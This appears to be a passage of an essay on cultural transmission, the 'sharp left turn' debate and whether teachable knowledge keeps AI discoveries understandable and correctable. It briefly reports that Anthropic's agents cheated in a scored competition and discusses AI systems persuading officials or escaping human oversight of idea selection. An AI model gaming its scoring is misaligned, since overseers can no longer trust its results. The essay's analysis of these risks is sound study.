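In 2023, Quintin Pope argued that humans differ from other animals because they pass on part of what they learn to the next generation. Other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but in his view they pass on only their genes. Once humans began to pass on learning too, it could accumulate, and their abilities grew very quickly without any sudden improvement in the brain. Pope wanted to show that human history is no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow far beyond what its developers can keep safe.

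If Pope is right, the channel explains why there is so much human knowledge, but not necessarily why people can understand it, because a wider channel would let through more knowledge of every kind. In his account, transmission is a source of progress, while in the argument about AI it is a constraint.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit (2023) thinks Pope has the history wrong. Animals had ways to pass things on besides their genes long before humans existed. Parents teach their young, mothers' hormones affect their offspring, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another monkey do the same. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in some parts of the monkey's brain, and Kulveit treats them as a high-capacity channel for imitation. He asks why animals had not already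 evolved to pass on more learning if doing so was such an easy gain.

Mirror neurons don't settle this, since a cell that responds when an animal sees an action doesn't prove that the animal can learn the action by watching. But Kulveit's main point is that culture may differ in kind from extra capacity. He imagines a world where repeating a particular 128-bit string casts a useful spell. Animals there might have plenty of capacity to pass the string on but never have found it. He compares the real change to connecting modems to old telephone lines, which suddenly lets the same wires carry much more.

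In a reply, Jacob Cannell argues that none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Learning can accumulate only once a species passes on enough to make up for what it loses through death. Kulveit answers that this supports his case, because symbolic language is a new way of using a channel, not just more data. They seem to agree on more than they admit, since both think something about communication changed. They differ mainly over whether anyone understands that change well enough to draw lessons for AI.

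Kulveit's own account raises a doubt about whether people chose which ideas survived at all. He describes culture as a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread through many brains and outlive each of them. Ideas can spread because they are true or useful, but also because they are catchy, and superstitions have survived many generations of teaching.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

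In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) says that Kulveit's post only confused him, and he criticises Pope for a different reason. He argues that progress requires people to generate ideas, pass them on, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope explains at length how people generate and pass on ideas, but not how they select and build on them. Without selection, a system that produces and transmits ideas fills up mostly with nonsense, as image searches did when misleading AI pictures flooded them.

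Byrnes distinguishes two ways to select ideas. One uses new outside evidence, such as an experiment. The other uses what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Mathematicians built nearly all of modern mathematics without a proof checker like Lean, and a group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn more mathematics without any new data. Mathematicians' discernment also improves with use, although nobody gives them the correct answers.

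Most research uses both, and in Byrnes's metaphor evidence is the fuel while discernment is "the engine and steering wheel". Somebody has to decide which experiment is worth doing and what its result means. He points out that some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others for the same amount of measurement. Natural selection gets by without discernment, but it needs an enormous number of trials. (Some traditional techniques, such as the last steps of cassava processing, may also owe more to trial and error than to anyone's judgement.)

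One objection is that people have made the least progress in subjects like moral philosophy and economics, where they have to rely on discernment. Byrnes accepts some truth in this. He adds that even a scientist who has already worked out the answer can use evidence to convince colleagues with poorer judgement. Philosophers lack that means of persuasion, so bad ideas survive longer and the people who hold them can appoint others like themselves.

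Teaching supports selection in a similar way. A scientist who has to explain an idea also lets other people judge it, and Byrnes notes that in a healthy field the newest textbooks leave out ideas that turned out to be wrong. But people can also judge ideas without being taught them, as a customer does when choosing between two telephones without learning to use the ideas behind them. Teaching can also happen without any judgment, as with the children who copy every useless step.

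An AI system can do without human learners and still depend on human judgement, or the reverse. A company could copy its models' weights freely and still have people choose which results to build on. It could also make its agents explain every discovery to other agents while a program chose among the results. In much of the 2026 work, programs such as Lean and Anthropic's scoring server took over part of the selection, while people still chose the problems and tests.

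When Byrnes first published his essay, he knew of no long-standing conjecture that AI had proved on its own, and he thought publicly available models did little of the selecting and accumulating of ideas themselves. The proofs of 2026 have made the first point outdated. Agents that build on each other's scored results have weakened the second, at least where a program can separate good ideas from bad ones. It is less clear how well AI systems select ideas in other subjects, which is where Byrnes thinks discernment matters most.

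### The same brains in every generation

Byrnes also stresses that people today, who make nuclear weapons, have basically the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, who made stone tools. He uses this to show how far a group can get by learning, without anyone improving its members' brains.

Byrnes's argument also suggests a better explanation for why knowledge stayed within people's reach, although this is an inference and not his own claim. If brains are similar in every generation, a discoverer has roughly the same memory and much the same sense of what is plausible as the people who will have to learn the discovery. Most ideas that no pupil could grasp would therefore never have occurred to the discoverer, leaving few for the teaching bottleneck to remove.

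Thompson and Griffiths's arrowhead model shows how hard it is to distinguish these explanations by results alone. In the worked example, the intuitive width was 103 pixels, the best width was 75, and noisy copying held the chain at 89. If people instead copied perfectly but stopped searching halfway because anything narrower looked wrong to them, the chain would also settle at (103 + 75)/2 = 89 pixels. Better copying would then make no difference, but a designer without the human sense of what looks right could go on to 75.

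Cases where people made discoveries without teaching each other are more informative. A reader of Kulveit's post points out that farming began independently in six places. The farmers in each place could presumably have understood the practices developed in the others. Leeuwenhoek's secret methods are hard to reconstruct because he didn't share them, and there is no sign that they were beyond human understanding.

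The case for similar brains also has gaps. The same reader suggests that human brains had grown larger by about 300,000 years ago and then reorganised a great deal over the next 250,000 years. This is speculative, and fossils can't show it directly, but brains may have changed more over the history of the species than Byrnes's argument implies. People today also vary, and some mathematicians have ideas that almost none of their colleagues can follow. Without the need to teach, more of those ideas might have accumulated in private notebooks.

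The need to teach seems to matter more when the discoverer is a machine. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, solutions stayed readable for people when the model had to convince a much smaller model, but not when it had to convince an equally large one. A requirement to teach therefore keeps ideas understandable to people only if the learner is human or has similar limits. Until recently all learners were human, so people never had to choose them with this in mind.

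### Knowledge that people understand and misuse

Neither explanation shows that discoveries served purposes that people share. Nuclear weapons rest on physics that universities teach to undergraduates. Trained people can check the calculations, explain why a chain reaction grows and use the same ideas to design a power station. Teachability did not prevent people from using this physics to build the bomb.

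Byrnes's more recent example is some research on dangerous viruses, which he thinks creates a risk of a catastrophic laboratory leak that far outweighs any benefit. Supporters of the research would dispute his estimate. But he is surely right that a lack of skill isn't what keeps people from stopping it, since governments allow it and often pay for it.

The danger of a discovery depends far more on what it lets people do than on whether they can understand it. OpenAI's proof that a fluid can, in theory, reach infinite speed under a carefully constructed force endangers nobody, even if no one understands it. A machine's design for a pathogen could be just as hard to read, and it would be very dangerous.

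Purposes can also change a great deal while every idea remains teachable. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have as many descendants as possible. She gave them a taste for sweet food, an interest in exploring and a desire for sex, which all worked well in Africa at the time. If she went away and came back now, she would find ice cream, video games and contraceptives. People taught each other every step towards these inventions, yet the results have little to do with what Ev wanted.

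The story is about whether humans kept to their designer's purpose, not whether they kept to their own. People who eat ice cream are doing something they like. But the drives people are born with are an obvious source of continuity in what they like. Byrnes notes that people are generally happy to leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will do. The drives they share with their children may be part of the reason, though Byrnes doesn't say so. An AI system with different drives could read every human textbook and use what it learned for other purposes.

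The best reply is that teachable knowledge lets other people object, regulate and correct. Physicists outside a weapons programme can work out what a bomb would do to a city and tell the public. When researchers could understand how Anthropic's agents had cheated, they disqualified the entries. Byrnes describes a version of this reply held by many optimists. If people take part in every stage of discovery, they can say what they want each time a discovery gives them new options. They don't have to foresee every invention, as Ev would have had to.

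This is a good reason to want knowledge to be understood, but it depends on more than teachability. Someone has to release the knowledge, and OpenAI kept its Yang–Mills proof secret for weeks while a few physicists examined it. People who object also need the power to change what happens. Byrnes worries that people will eventually build AI systems that generate, select and accumulate ideas without people, who will then no longer be there to object. An AI could explain its discoveries to them, but one persuasive enough to talk officials out of dangerous virus research could also talk them into something worse.

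Objecting often takes less understanding than the reply suggests. In Byrnes's summary of the optimists' case, a person who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. When a danger is that obvious, people need to know only what the thing would do, not how it works. Understanding matters more when the consequences are hidden. For example, engineers can measure whether agents learn faster with the learning rule that DeepMind's meta-network discovered. But if the rule also gave those agents an unwanted tendency that no test covered, nobody could find that tendency by reading the rule.
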